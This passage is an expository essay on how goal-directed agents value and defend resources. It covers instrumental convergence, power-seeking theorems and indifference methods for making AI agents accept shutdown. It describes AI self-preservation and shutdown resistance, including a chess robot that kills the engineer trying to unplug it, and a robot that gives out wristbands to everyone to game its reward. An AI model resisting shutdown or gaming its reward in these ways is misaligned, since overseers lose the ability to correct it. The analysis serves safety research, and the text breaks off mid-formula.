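# How goal-directed agents that are indifferent to their own resources behave when they lose them

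## What it means for an agent to be indifferent to its own resources

In the loosest sense, an agent is indifferent to its own resources when losing them does not change what it does. The agent can be a person, an army, a firm or a computer program, and the resources can be money, equipment, soldiers, allies or the agent's own continued operation. Such an agent is hard to predict or deter, because a threat ordinarily works by putting at risk something the other side would mind losing. The subject has no settled name and draws on decision theory, the economics of war and research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

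Suppose a machine uses ten robots to guard a water pump. Its only task is to have the pump running when a relief crew arrives on Sunday. On Monday night, raiders destroy four of the robots. The other six keep to their rounds and don't chase the raiders. The machine doesn't ask for replacements or move anything under cover.

A machine that guards a pump with ten robots might lose four of them in a raid and not react for at least three different reasons, though an observer would probably say in each case that it does not care about its robots. In the first case, the pump stands in the open, where every robot counts, so the loss hurts the machine's chances of protecting it. But the raid came without warning, there are no spare parts, and the six remaining robots are already where they are most useful, so no reaction would help. In the second case, the pump is behind a thick wall and the machine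 needs only one robot, to work the valve, so the four it lost were spare. In the third case, the pump is in the open and the loss again hurts the machine's chances, but its designers have set up its decision rule so that losing robots never affects its choices.

Suppose that the chance of a running pump on Sunday depends on the number of robots as follows (the figures are illustrative).

| Robots left | Pump in the open | Pump behind a wall |
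|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 99% |
| 6 | 85% | 99% |
| 1 | 40% | 99% |
| 0 | 10% | 20% |

On Tuesday each machine sees raiders coming for five of its six robots. It can shut a gate to keep them out, but the gate silts up the intake, which lowers its chance of success by five percentage points. The ordinary machine at the open pump shuts the gate, giving up 5 points to save 45. The machine behind the wall leaves it open because those five robots add nothing to its chances. The machine with the special decision rule also leaves it open, and its chances fall from 85% to 40%. These last two machines still look alike until raiders come for the last robot. Then the machine behind the wall shuts the gate at once, giving up 5 points to save 79, while the one with the special decision rule still leaves it open.

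### Agents, goals and the price of a loss

An agent here is anything whose behaviour we can predict by assuming that it pursues a goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who wrote some of the earliest work on what advanced AI systems would do by default, describes an intelligent system in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. His description applies whether the system uses neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) requires only that the system behave roughly as if it were maximising some objective, whether somebody wrote that objective down, training produced it or it emerged. Neither definition requires feelings, so saying that such an agent "wants" or "minds" something is shorthand for which outcomes it acts to bring about.

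A utility function represents the agent's goal by giving each possible outcome a score, with higher scores for outcomes the agent ranks higher. For the pump guard, the score is 1 if the pump is running on Sunday and 0 if it is not. Since the agent rarely knows which outcome an action will lead to, it takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's score multiplied by its probability. With six robots at the open pump, the expected utility is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85, so the percentages in the table are already expected utilities.

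This assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent. Omohundro gives the example of somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, burning fuel without getting anywhere better. Clark adds that the argument does not cover an agent with incomplete preferences, one that does not rank some pairs of outcomes. One way of building an agent that tolerates shutdown relies on this exception.

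A resource is anything the agent can use to bring about outcomes. It can have instrumental value, final value, or both. A rifle has instrumental value to a soldier because it helps him do something else, and final value to a collector who wants it for its own sake and would feel its loss even if he never meant to fire it.

The instrumental value of a resource is the expected utility that the agent would lose without it. Write V(r) for the highest expected utility that the agent can reach with r units of a resource. Losing one unit then lowers this by V(r) − V(r − 1), and losing several lowers it by the sum of the steps. At the open pump, losing the first four robots lowers expected utility by 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. This is twice the reduction from shutting the gate, so the ordinary machine would have shut the gate on Monday too if it had seen anyone coming. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in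 *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, state when a resource has positive value in their model of an agent with a utility function: the agent's best strategy must contain some action that it can take only if it holds that resource. If there is no such action, the resource has zero instrumental value. The value is never negative in their model, because extra resources can only widen the agent's choice of actions.

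### Three kinds of indifference

The standard example of an agent with *no final value for resources* is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It values its factory, money and computers only for the paperclips they will lead to, and on the last day of production it would turn the factory into paperclips if that yielded a few more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalize this idea by dividing the world into regions and calling an agent indifferent to a region if the agent's utility does not depend on the region's state. Anything the agent does there is then purely instrumental. A paperclip machine may still defend its factory as fiercely as an owner who loves the place, because losing it would mean millions fewer paperclips.

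An agent has *no use for more resources* when a loss leaves its prospects unchanged, or nearly so. The standard case is an agent whose task is already assured, like the guard behind the wall. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an agent with access to reliable expert advice, which may have little need of its own intelligence and so be "indifferent to these resources". He also mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently and then digests part of its own brain, for which it has little further use.

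A modest goal does not by itself make an agent indifferent to losing resources. Bostrom points out that an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, go on spending resources to check the count, and then to check the check. Each check adds less than the one before, but even a tiny gain is better than none if checking uses up nothing else the agent cares about. A small disadvantage to acquiring or keeping resources can remove this remaining incentive, and most real agents face such disadvantages.

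*Built-in disregard* comes from an agent's designers. The usual example is an agent that ignores the possibility of being switched off. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) collects techniques that adjust an agent's reward so that it has no motive to make such an event more or less likely. The loss may still ruin the task. At the open pump, the guard with the special decision rule let its chance of success fall by 45 percentage points.

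These kinds of indifference can overlap, since they concern different things. The second guard, behind its wall, places no final value on its robots and also has more of them than it needs. Final value depends on what the agent's goal contains. Usefulness also depends on the agent's circumstances, so it can change overnight. If the wall came down, that guard would start to count its robots. Disregard depends on how the designers built the agent, and if they did their work properly, it should survive a change of circumstances.

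### Why an agent with no wish to survive may still protect itself

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine with no desire for power may still resist its operators taking things away from it, although people often infer the opposite. He claimed that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain drives, including self-protection and the acquisition of resources, and defined these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His favourite illustration is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) extends this reasoning from the robot to its possessions, arguing that it would harden itself against damage, store its data redundantly and spread its information over several places.

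Bostrom gave the idea its current name, instrumental convergence. His thesis is that some instrumental values would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one example. Even an agent designed to place no final value on its own survival would, under a fairly wide range of conditions, care instrumentally and to some degree about surviving, because it could then do more for its goal later. Bostrom is wary of calling this a "drive" because the word suggests a psychological tug. He notes that people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

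The qualifications matter for a machine with ten robots. Software can copy itself, so Bostrom thinks that preserving any particular copy need not be important to it. Omohundro likewise observes that losing one copy is less catastrophic when many are running. But he still expects each copy to want to preserve itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

Researchers disagree about how strong the convergence is. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent would choose if its desires were picked at random. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires but, as Clark reports, no better than even odds that the agent's choices promote its own survival. Clark replies that a specific goal can be enough to show that shutdown matters, without considering random desires. If the goal requires the agent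 to operate for some period, then shutdown during that period means, by definition, that the goal is less fully achieved. That reply seems right for the pump guard, whose task runs until Sunday. Clark concedes that it does not show how large the incentive is. Mathematical results on power-seeking, which hold for most goals under certain symmetry conditions, do not show this for a particular agent either.

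### Not seeking power, and not defending what one has

Not seeking power and not defending what one has are separate properties, and an agent can have either without the other. Whether it seeks more resources depends on what the next unit would add, while whether it defends its resources depends on what they already contribute. Suppose the open pump has ten guard posts. An eleventh robot would stand idle, so V(11) = V(10) and the machine would not cross the yard to collect one. It would still give up as much as ten percentage points to keep raiders from taking four of its ten robots. Diminishing returns make it common for an agent to look unambitious until something threatens the resources it has.

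Bostrom lists circumstances in which acquiring more resources isn't worthwhile for an agent. The agent may lack the technology to gather them efficiently, or it may start late, when competitors have already taken what was within reach. These are reasons not to expand, but they don't give the agent a reason to give up resources it already has.

A machine can also do the opposite and acquire resources without defending them. If it loses half a percentage point for each robot it builds before the next raid, it loses 2.5 points by replacing five robots and 5 points by shutting the gate. It will then let the raiders take the robots, and it will build new ones. An opponent who concluded from this passivity that the machine had no interest in having robots would be mistaken.

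### What indifference is not

An agent that is indifferent to a loss neither wants the loss nor wants to avoid it. Indifference is easy to mistake for wanting the loss when seen from outside, and the distinction is central to work on shutdown. Soares and colleagues introduced the word "corrigible" in 2015 for agents that accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists their conditions, which include that the agent should neither prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button nor cause the button to be pressed. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models these two faults as separate actions, BLOCK and CAUSE. A machine that scored higher when off than when on would choose CAUSE and be useless. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the condition against causing shutdown, on the ground that an agent might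 rightly encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. In the pump guard example, an indifferent machine would give up nothing to keep a robot or to be rid of one, whereas a machine that wanted to lose robots would give something up to open the gate.

An agent's indifference to its own losses also doesn't imply that it wants to harm others, or that it is unwilling to. Omohundro's chess robot may kill the engineer who keeps trying to unplug it, simply because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. In the toy universe of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent that gives zero weight to one region will, from almost any starting point, burn nearly everything there for energy to use elsewhere, without any ill will toward the region. A desire for revenge is a separate trait. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with observing that an agent in a conflict might add retribution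 to its own utility function, even to its own detriment, and let others see that it has done so, because this makes its threats credible. A guard that had done this would have sent robots after the raiders on Monday night, whether or not the chase helped the pump.

Patience is the trait most likely to be mistaken for indifference, because a patient agent may also do nothing for a long time after a loss, for example while it waits for spare parts to get cheaper. But a patient agent gives more weight to later outcomes, so a lasting loss matters more to it than to an impatient one. Suppose a robot pumps one tank of water a week indefinitely, and the agent values each week's water at d times the previous week's. The robot is then worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d) tanks, which is 2 tanks to an impatient agent with d = 0.5 and 100 to a patient one with d = 0.99. Bostrom makes a related point about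 technology, where a very high discount rate, meaning great impatience, strongly discourages investment. An impatient agent therefore resembles an indifferent one more than a patient agent does, at least where the resource yields its benefits slowly.

Four questions follow. What does each kind of agent do to protect its resources before anyone takes them? What does it do with what is left afterwards? Does it give in when an opponent threatens to take more and offers terms? If the two sides fight, does its indifference to losses help it win?

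## When a goal makes resources worth defending, and when it does not

An agent that values resources only as a means to its goal will defend a unit when losing it would reduce the agent's expected utility more than defending it would. If V(n) is the highest expected utility the agent can achieve with n units, losing one unit reduces it by V(n) − V(n − 1). This drop usually changes with n, so an agent may give up one unit without a struggle and later fight hard for an identical one.

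Suppose an agent has to get a message to a town across the mountains. It has ten drones, each with a 0.5 chance of arriving, independently of the others, and one arrival is enough. With n drones, the probability that all of them fail is 0.5ⁿ, so the message arrives with probability V(n) = 1 − 0.5ⁿ. Losing one of n drones therefore lowers the chance of success by V(n) − V(n − 1) = 0.5ⁿ. This is about 0.001 for the loss of one of ten drones and 0.5 for the loss of the last one.

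Now suppose a thief tries to steal one drone. The agent can stop the thief by posting a lookout, but this delays the launch into worse weather and lowers the chance of success by 0.01. With ten drones, the agent lets the thief take one, because losing it lowers the chance of success by only 0.001. It does the same with nine, eight and seven. With six, losing one would lower the chance by 0.016, so the agent posts the lookout.

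| Drones left | Chance that the message arrives | Price of losing one | Does the agent pay 0.01 to keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9990 | 0.0010 | No |
| 8 | 0.9961 | 0.0039 | No |
| 7 | 0.9922 | 0.0078 | No |
| 6 | 0.9844 | 0.0156 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.8750 | 0.1250 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | Yes |

An opponent who watched the first four thefts could easily conclude that the agent doesn't care about its drones, and so wrongly expect it to tolerate the fifth.

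The size of a raid matters too. Suppose one lookout, at the same cost of 0.01, can stop a whole gang. A gang that comes for four of the ten drones at once threatens a loss of V(10) − V(6) = 0.015, so the agent stops it. If thieves take the same four drones one at a time, the agent doesn't resist, even if it foresees all four thefts, because stopping each one separately would cost 0.04 in total to prevent the same loss of 0.015.

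Other goals produce other patterns. Suppose the agent wants to deliver as many parcels as possible, each drone delivers one, and each parcel adds 0.1 to its utility. A drone is then worth 0.1 whether the agent has ten or one, so the agent uses the lookout every time. If each parcel added only 0.005, it would not protect any drone, even the last. A goal that needs all ten drones, such as lifting one heavy load, reverses the pattern seen with the message. If there are no replacements, losing one drone makes the goal impossible, and the other nine are then worth nothing.

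### What researchers have proved about agents with unknown goals

We can work out how much a resource is worth to an agent only if we know the agent's goal. For cases where the goal is unknown, researchers have tried to prove that resources, or power in a wider sense, are worth having for most goals.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the universe is divided into regions, and the agent allocates its resources among them at each time step. The resources in a region determine which actions the agent can take there, and those actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the scores it gives to the regions' final states, and it picks the best strategy its resources allow. Their main theorem concerns a region whose state doesn't affect that sum. They call a plan for such a region a "cheap lunch" if it preserves the resources the agent puts in and at some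 point yields extra. They have in mind things like solar panels, which return the energy used to make them. If the extra resources allow a better strategy elsewhere than the agent could carry out without any extra, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

The proof replaces any strategy that gains nothing from the region with one that scores higher. The original strategy's score elsewhere can't exceed the best score possible without extra resources. The replacement uses the cheap lunch to gain resources from the region, then uses them for a better strategy elsewhere. The total rises because events inside the region don't affect the score, so the original strategy was not optimal. If the agent does care about the region, but only up to some amount, the same argument works whenever the gain elsewhere is larger than that amount.

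An agent may still alter a region it values. In the paper's toy universe, the agent scores points for 1s. It can burn a bit for a unit of energy, which permanently ruins the bit, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Even in a region the agent values, at most one 0 remains, because if two were left, the agent could burn one and use the energy to set the other to 1.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write about taking resources, but their proof also applies to losing them. An agent that loses access to a region's resources can do no better than the best strategy available without extra resources. This leaves it worse off because the proof assumes that extra resources make a better strategy possible. If the agent can already achieve the best outcome without them, that assumption fails and the theorem does not apply. Even in the toy universe, the result that the agent burns nearly everything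 in a region it does not value requires enough 0s elsewhere for the agent to spend the energy on.

The model also leaves out wear and tear. In *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022), Neyer, a self-described amateur, points out that an AI in a data centre depends on technicians, chip makers and power stations that it may not fully understand. If it stripped the wrong region of resources, it could destroy something that keeps it running, so looking after other agents may be its safest course. Richard Ngo replied in the comments that this is a good argument against suddenly killing humans but not against gradually automating them away. Donald Hobson replied that an AI would quickly stop relying on chips made by humans. An agent can value an ally highly without being fond of it, until it finds a substitute.

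Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked which actions are best for most goals. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. It multiplies rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E is the average over a range of reward functions. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step. So a state has high power if an agent starting there could do well under many different goals.

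Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state for ever, and that state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The largest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), so losing one of two places to settle reduces power by 1/6, while losing one of ten reduces it by about 0.009. Losing an option matters less when there are more of them, much as it did with the drones, although this calculation doesn't assume that one success is enough.

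Their theorem applies to two actions when the futures that one opens up include a copy of the futures that the other opens up, with different states in the same arrangement. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the theorem, which also requires that no third action leads to these states. If we list all the ways of reshuffling any reward function's rewards among the states, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many of these reshufflings as the other. This is because every reshuffling that favours the action with fewer options has a counterpart, made by swapping the rewards of the matching states, that favours the action with more.

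A shut-down agent has only one future, so a copy of it is easy to find among the options of an agent that keeps running. Turner and colleagues showed in a small example that if the agent cares about its average reward over time, avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the reshufflings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three-quarters, and suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions of this kind would make dying immediately the best choice for Pac-Man.

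Both models make fairly specific assumptions about the environment. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a more general result. He uses finite decision trees in which choices and chance events lead to one of at least three outcomes. Each strategy gives a probability distribution over the outcomes, which he calls a lottery. A position in the tree is more powerful if it offers a wider range of lotteries. To represent ignorance of the agent's goal, he draws its utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance, excludes no pattern of utilities and has zero probability of producing an agent that values all outcomes equally.

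On his simplest definition, one position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. A random agent is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, because the extra lotteries can't make it worse, and for some utility functions one of them is the best available. A more demanding definition requires the set of lotteries to expand in every direction. The agent then chooses the more powerful position with probability 1, because the larger set contains a slightly better version of whichever lottery the agent likes best in the smaller set, one that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

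Survival roughly fits the first definition. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and if we idealise somewhat, a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. Tarsney thinks that all-purpose resources such as money and energy can satisfy the more demanding definition, though he calls this connection more tenuous because few resources help with every goal.

The two definitions imply different things about how much risk an agent will accept to avoid a loss. If a position is better in every direction, any agent with preferences will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get or keep it. If the position merely adds a few lotteries, the agent may accept no risk. In the message example, an agent with one drone would accept a risk of total failure of up to 1 in 3 to get a second, while an agent with nine would accept up to about 1 in 1,000 to get a tenth.

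Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither definition often applies. Tarsney therefore also compares positions after relabelling the outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do with states. If one position contains a relabelled copy of the other, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it, but not necessarily more likely. Suppose one path leads to a lottery that makes outcome A likelier than B, and another leads to a choice between two lotteries that both make B likelier than A. The second path offers more lotteries, but the agent takes it only if it prefers B, which has a probability of one half. The agent is strictly more likely to choose the more powerful position if that position also extends beyond the relabelled copy in every direction.

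He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent eliminate any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the other at 0 prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0 prefers the second, where its expected utility is 0.25 instead of 0.11. Which position a random agent would tend to choose therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

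Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. He expects it to be more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would let them bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. For ordinary resources, the theorems mostly concern whether keeping them has positive value to the agent. They don't establish whether that value is 0.5 or 0.001, and the agent's behaviour depends on how large it is.

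### From useful to pursued

An agent may not do everything it can to keep a resource, even if the resource is useful to its goal. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis, that some things would help with many goals and that agents will pursue those things. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. His main target is an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

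Suppose that, in the message example, stopping a thief also means injuring a bystander, which the agent's utility function counts as a loss of 0.2. Defending a drone now lowers utility by 0.21 instead of 0.01, so the agent lets drones go until only two are left, even though each drone is as useful for the message as before. The utility the agent would lose with a drone still helps to predict its behaviour, provided that we also count every effect of defence that the agent cares about.

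Thorstad makes a similar point against Benson-Tilsen and Soares. The weight their agent gives each region comes from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers. If they weighted the region where humans live heavily, the theorems would imply that the agent moves resources into that region. He adds that designers could also limit the agent's utility, make it averse to risk or give it moral constraints. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recommend either choosing a goal with the right incentives or not building agents that maximise at all. They disagree with Thorstad mainly about how hard this is. They think it is not yet clear how to do it reliably, while he thinks that anyone who relies on that difficulty has to argue for it.

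In his 2026 paper, Thorstad objects to counting reward functions. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else the agent could do, and Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that entering tends to be optimal. If agents would enter, designers have an easy way to retire them. If they wouldn't, because one way of counting sheep is much like another, then the number of available states doesn't reliably predict what agents will do.

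Thorstad also argues that we learn little about a particular agent by reshuffling its rewards, because the agent acts on the values it has. Suppose somebody values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Their upbringing made the first set of values much more likely than the second, and Thorstad expects training to do the same for an AI system with a reasonable capacity for learning values.

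Gallow finds even odds for randomly chosen desires because of a symmetry. If an agent's desires for different outcomes are independent and symmetric around the same average, the difference in expected utility between two actions is as likely to be negative as positive. He also finds a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later, which brings him closer to Turner and colleagues. But according to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

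Gallow warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results, though elementary, also show when an agent would accept a loss or a risk to gain power, and that they cover more specific aims such as survival. He accepts that an agent might be averse to power-seeking as such, but thinks that someone who knows nothing about the agent's preferences should consider it equally likely to be attracted to power-seeking. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

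That reply assumes we know nothing about the agent's preferences. Thorstad objects that we usually know something, because people design and train these systems. He seems right that counting possible goals is a weak basis for predicting what a particular system will do. But his objection has much less force when we know the goal. The message agent defends its sixth drone because the drone improves its chances, whatever proportion of other possible agents would do the same.

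Whether an agent wants power is a separate question from how strongly it wants it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which may seek power without obliterating all their competitors because they may also place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. There is also some doubt about what it means to help a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument requires an account of this, and rejects two existing accounts, one of which uses probability, as a basis for dangerous convergence. The prices above avoid part of the problem by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility, which not every agent has to do.

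### Goals that leave little use for more

An agent most clearly has no use for more resources when its goal is satiable, meaning that beyond some point extra resources add nothing. If one courier were certain to get the message through a tunnel, V(1) and V(2) would both be 1, and losing one of two couriers would make no difference. The pump guard behind its wall was in this position with anything from one to ten robots.

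A bounded goal has a maximum utility, but the agent may never quite reach it. With the message, for example, utility cannot exceed 1, and every extra drone still helps a little. The bound does limit how many units can be worth defending. If an agent loses its n units one after another, the drops in V add up to V(n) − V(0), which is at most 1 when utility runs from 0 to 1. No more than 99 of those losses can therefore lower V by more than 0.01 each. If defending a unit uses up 0.01 of utility, an agent with 10,000 units and a goal of this kind would let the next unit go at almost every stage. An agent that wants as many parcels delivered as possible, with no upper limit, may defend all 10,000.

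Another proposal is to build an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold of expected utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the idea to Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing" in 1956. With a threshold of 0.95, the message agent would accept five drones, which give it a 0.97 chance, and would have no reason to keep a sixth. But it would have no reason to refuse a sixth either, and it might still acquire many more, because a plan to collect a thousand drones would also pass the threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that an agent could also satisfice by building a powerful second agent that maximises.

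An easily satisfied agent can still care about keeping some of its resources. Tarsney describes an "easy to please" agent, which finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible. This agent particularly wants the power to protect itself against the few outcomes it finds very bad. It might let somebody take its factories, which could only improve an already good outcome, but fight to keep a fire engine, which could help prevent a very bad one.

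A drone can become more worth defending as a deadline approaches. Suppose that each drone can make one attempt a day and that a failed drone returns to try again. With n drones and t days left, the message fails only if all n × t attempts fail, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.5ⁿᵗ. With two drones and ten days left, losing one lowers that chance by only about 0.001, because the other has plenty of time to get through. With one day left, losing one lowers it by 0.25. If the agent defends a drone only when losing it would lower the chance of success by more than 0.01, it starts protecting its spare when six days remain. After the last attempt, both drones are worthless to it.

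An approaching deadline can make an agent defend its spare resources more, because it has less time to make up for their loss. The value of the last remaining drone instead falls, from 0.999 with ten days left to 0.5 with one. For a parcel agent whose drones each deliver one parcel a day, the value of a drone is proportional to the number of days left, so it falls steadily to zero.

An agent with a short horizon gives little weight to anything beyond the next few steps. Turner and colleagues discuss the extreme case of γ = 0, in which the agent looks only at the reward in the next state. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, an action that leads to many later options is no more likely to be best than one that leads to few. Even this agent will protect what it needs for the next step.

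A patient agent minds a lasting loss more, but patience doesn't make every loss more serious. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, its power in the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is 1% of the range. A patient agent therefore loses little power from a setback it can reverse in one step, for example by rebuilding, but may lose a great deal from one it can't reverse.

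### Would the agent still want more, to be surer of success?

One objection, suggested by Bostrom's example of an agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, is that even a modest goal leaves an agent wanting more resources. This is true for the message. An eleventh drone raises the chance of success from 0.9990 to 0.9995, and no number of drones raises it to 1. If adding drones has no downside for the agent, it will take as many as it can get.

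A small cost changes this a great deal. If each drone costs 0.01 to acquire, the agent stops at six, which is also where it begins to defend them. It stops at nine if the cost is 0.001, at 19 if it is one millionth, and at 29 if it is one billionth, so each thousandfold fall in the cost adds only ten drones. The parcel agent, which gains 0.1 from each drone, would take any number at any of these costs. An agent with a goal like the message does want more drones to be surer of success, but only weakly.

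The objection is stronger if the agent cares only about its message. It then has a reason not to acquire a drone only if doing so makes the message less likely to arrive, for example by using up time or provoking a neighbour. A very capable agent might find many resources it could take without doing either. Its designers could add a penalty for taking resources, but a modest goal wouldn't create one by itself.

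Acquiring power on a large scale usually involves some risk, which weakens the objection. Tarsney expects nearly absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or the drawbacks of seeking it are too great. An agent with ten drones has such good prospects that even if absolute power guaranteed the message's arrival, it would raise the probability by less than 0.001. The agent would therefore refuse any attempt with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the message. Taking away nine of its drones would make it accept any risk below 1 in 2.

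The example also assumes that the drones fail independently. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that a storm has closed the mountain pass to all of them. Ten drones then give a 0.949 chance of success, and an eleventh adds less than 0.0005. But a reliable radio that doesn't depend on the pass would add about 0.05. So an agent that is nearly indifferent to having more of one resource can still have a strong reason to get another.

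Expected losses can also make spare resources valuable. If the agent knows that thieves will take eight of its ten drones before the launch whatever it does, the ten are worth as much as two. Losing one more now lowers its expected utility by 0.25 instead of 0.001. The agent will give up 0.01 of expected utility to protect that drone, and it will keep acquiring drones at 0.01 each until it has fourteen.

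## Agents built to disregard a loss

An agent that expects thieves to take most of its drones ordinarily guards the rest and gathers more. Its designers can instead build it to disregard the theft, even if its goal is insatiable and it needs every drone. Researchers developed the techniques for this mainly to keep agents from resisting shutdown, but with some changes the mathematics also covers attacks and thefts.

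Armstrong and O'Rourke distinguish three goals a designer may have. With *event-dependent rewards*, the agent's reward depends on whether some event happens, but the agent has no motive to make the event more or less likely. With *effective disbelief*, the agent acts as if the event could never happen. With *seamless transition*, the agent pursues one reward up to a certain time and another afterwards, without planning for the change.

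The first two goals depend on whether the agent can influence the event. A policy, π, is a rule that tells the agent what to do after every possible history of observations and actions. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event X "unriggable" if, after any history h, it has the same probability under every policy:

P(X | h, π) = P(X | h, π′) for all policies π and π′.

A storm is unriggable for an agent with ten drones. A theft is riggable if posting a lookout would put the thief off.

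Their example of a riggable event involves a robot at a concert venue. At the door, it gives wristbands to visitors who look old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving somebody with a wristband and loses one for serving somebody without. Staff check the age of one visitor in a hundred, and the robot loses a point if they find it made a mistake at the door. The robot gives everybody a wristband, because it can then expect about 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.50 if it judges them honestly.

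One remedy is to base the bar reward on whether the visitor *would* have a wristband if the robot had always asked for proof of age. Only the visitor's age affects this, so the robot can't manipulate it and goes back to giving wristbands only to people it believes are adults. Similarly, designers who want an agent to change tasks after an attack could make the change depend on whether an attack would have happened under some fixed routine. The agent then can't change its task by provoking or preventing attacks. But real events no longer decide which task it has, so Armstrong and O'Rourke don't recommend this method where people want to use the event to control the agent.

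### Acting as if the attack will never come

Effective disbelief requires only a small change to the reward. Suppose an agent has to deploy equipment, and there is a 0.4 chance of an attack whatever the agent does. Exposed deployment earns 10 points if there is no attack and nothing if there is one. Sheltered deployment earns 8 either way. Suppose the designers then change the reward so that, if an attack comes, the agent gets a fixed number of points, c, whichever deployment it chose.

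| Deployment | Reward without an attack | Reward with an attack | Expected reward, ordinary agent | Expected reward if an attack always pays c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 + 0.4c |
| Sheltered | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4.8 + 0.4c |

The ordinary agent takes shelter because it expects 8 points there and 6 in the open. The agent with the changed reward deploys in the open, which is better by 1.2 points for any value of c. An agent convinced that no attack would come would also deploy in the open, because it would expect 10 points there and 8 in shelter.

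The general argument is short. Let q be the probability of the event, R the original reward and E the expected value. With the constant in place, the agent maximises

qc + (1 − q) × E[R | no event].

If the event is unriggable, the agent can't change q, so it can raise this total only by raising E[R | no event]. It would maximise the same quantity if it thought the event impossible. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare this to betting on a coin. Someone who is sure the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds, and so will someone whose reward doesn't depend on the bet when the coin lands heads.

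The agent can still accurately estimate the chance of an attack at 0.4, and report that estimate if asked, while choosing as if the chance were zero. Ignoring the risk lowers its average score on the original reward to 6 points, compared with 8 for the ordinary agent.

### What the agent does once the attack has come

Under the constant reward, the agent gets c after an attack whether it repairs the equipment, runs away, surrenders or does nothing. Every action is equally good, so the theory doesn't predict which it will choose. That depends on how its program breaks ties. If it isn't sure whether an attack has taken place, it keeps acting as though none has, because its choices affect its reward only if there was no attack.

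Seamless transition gives the agent something to do afterwards. Designers specify a second reward, R′, and add a one-off correction at the moment of the change. The correction is

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h),

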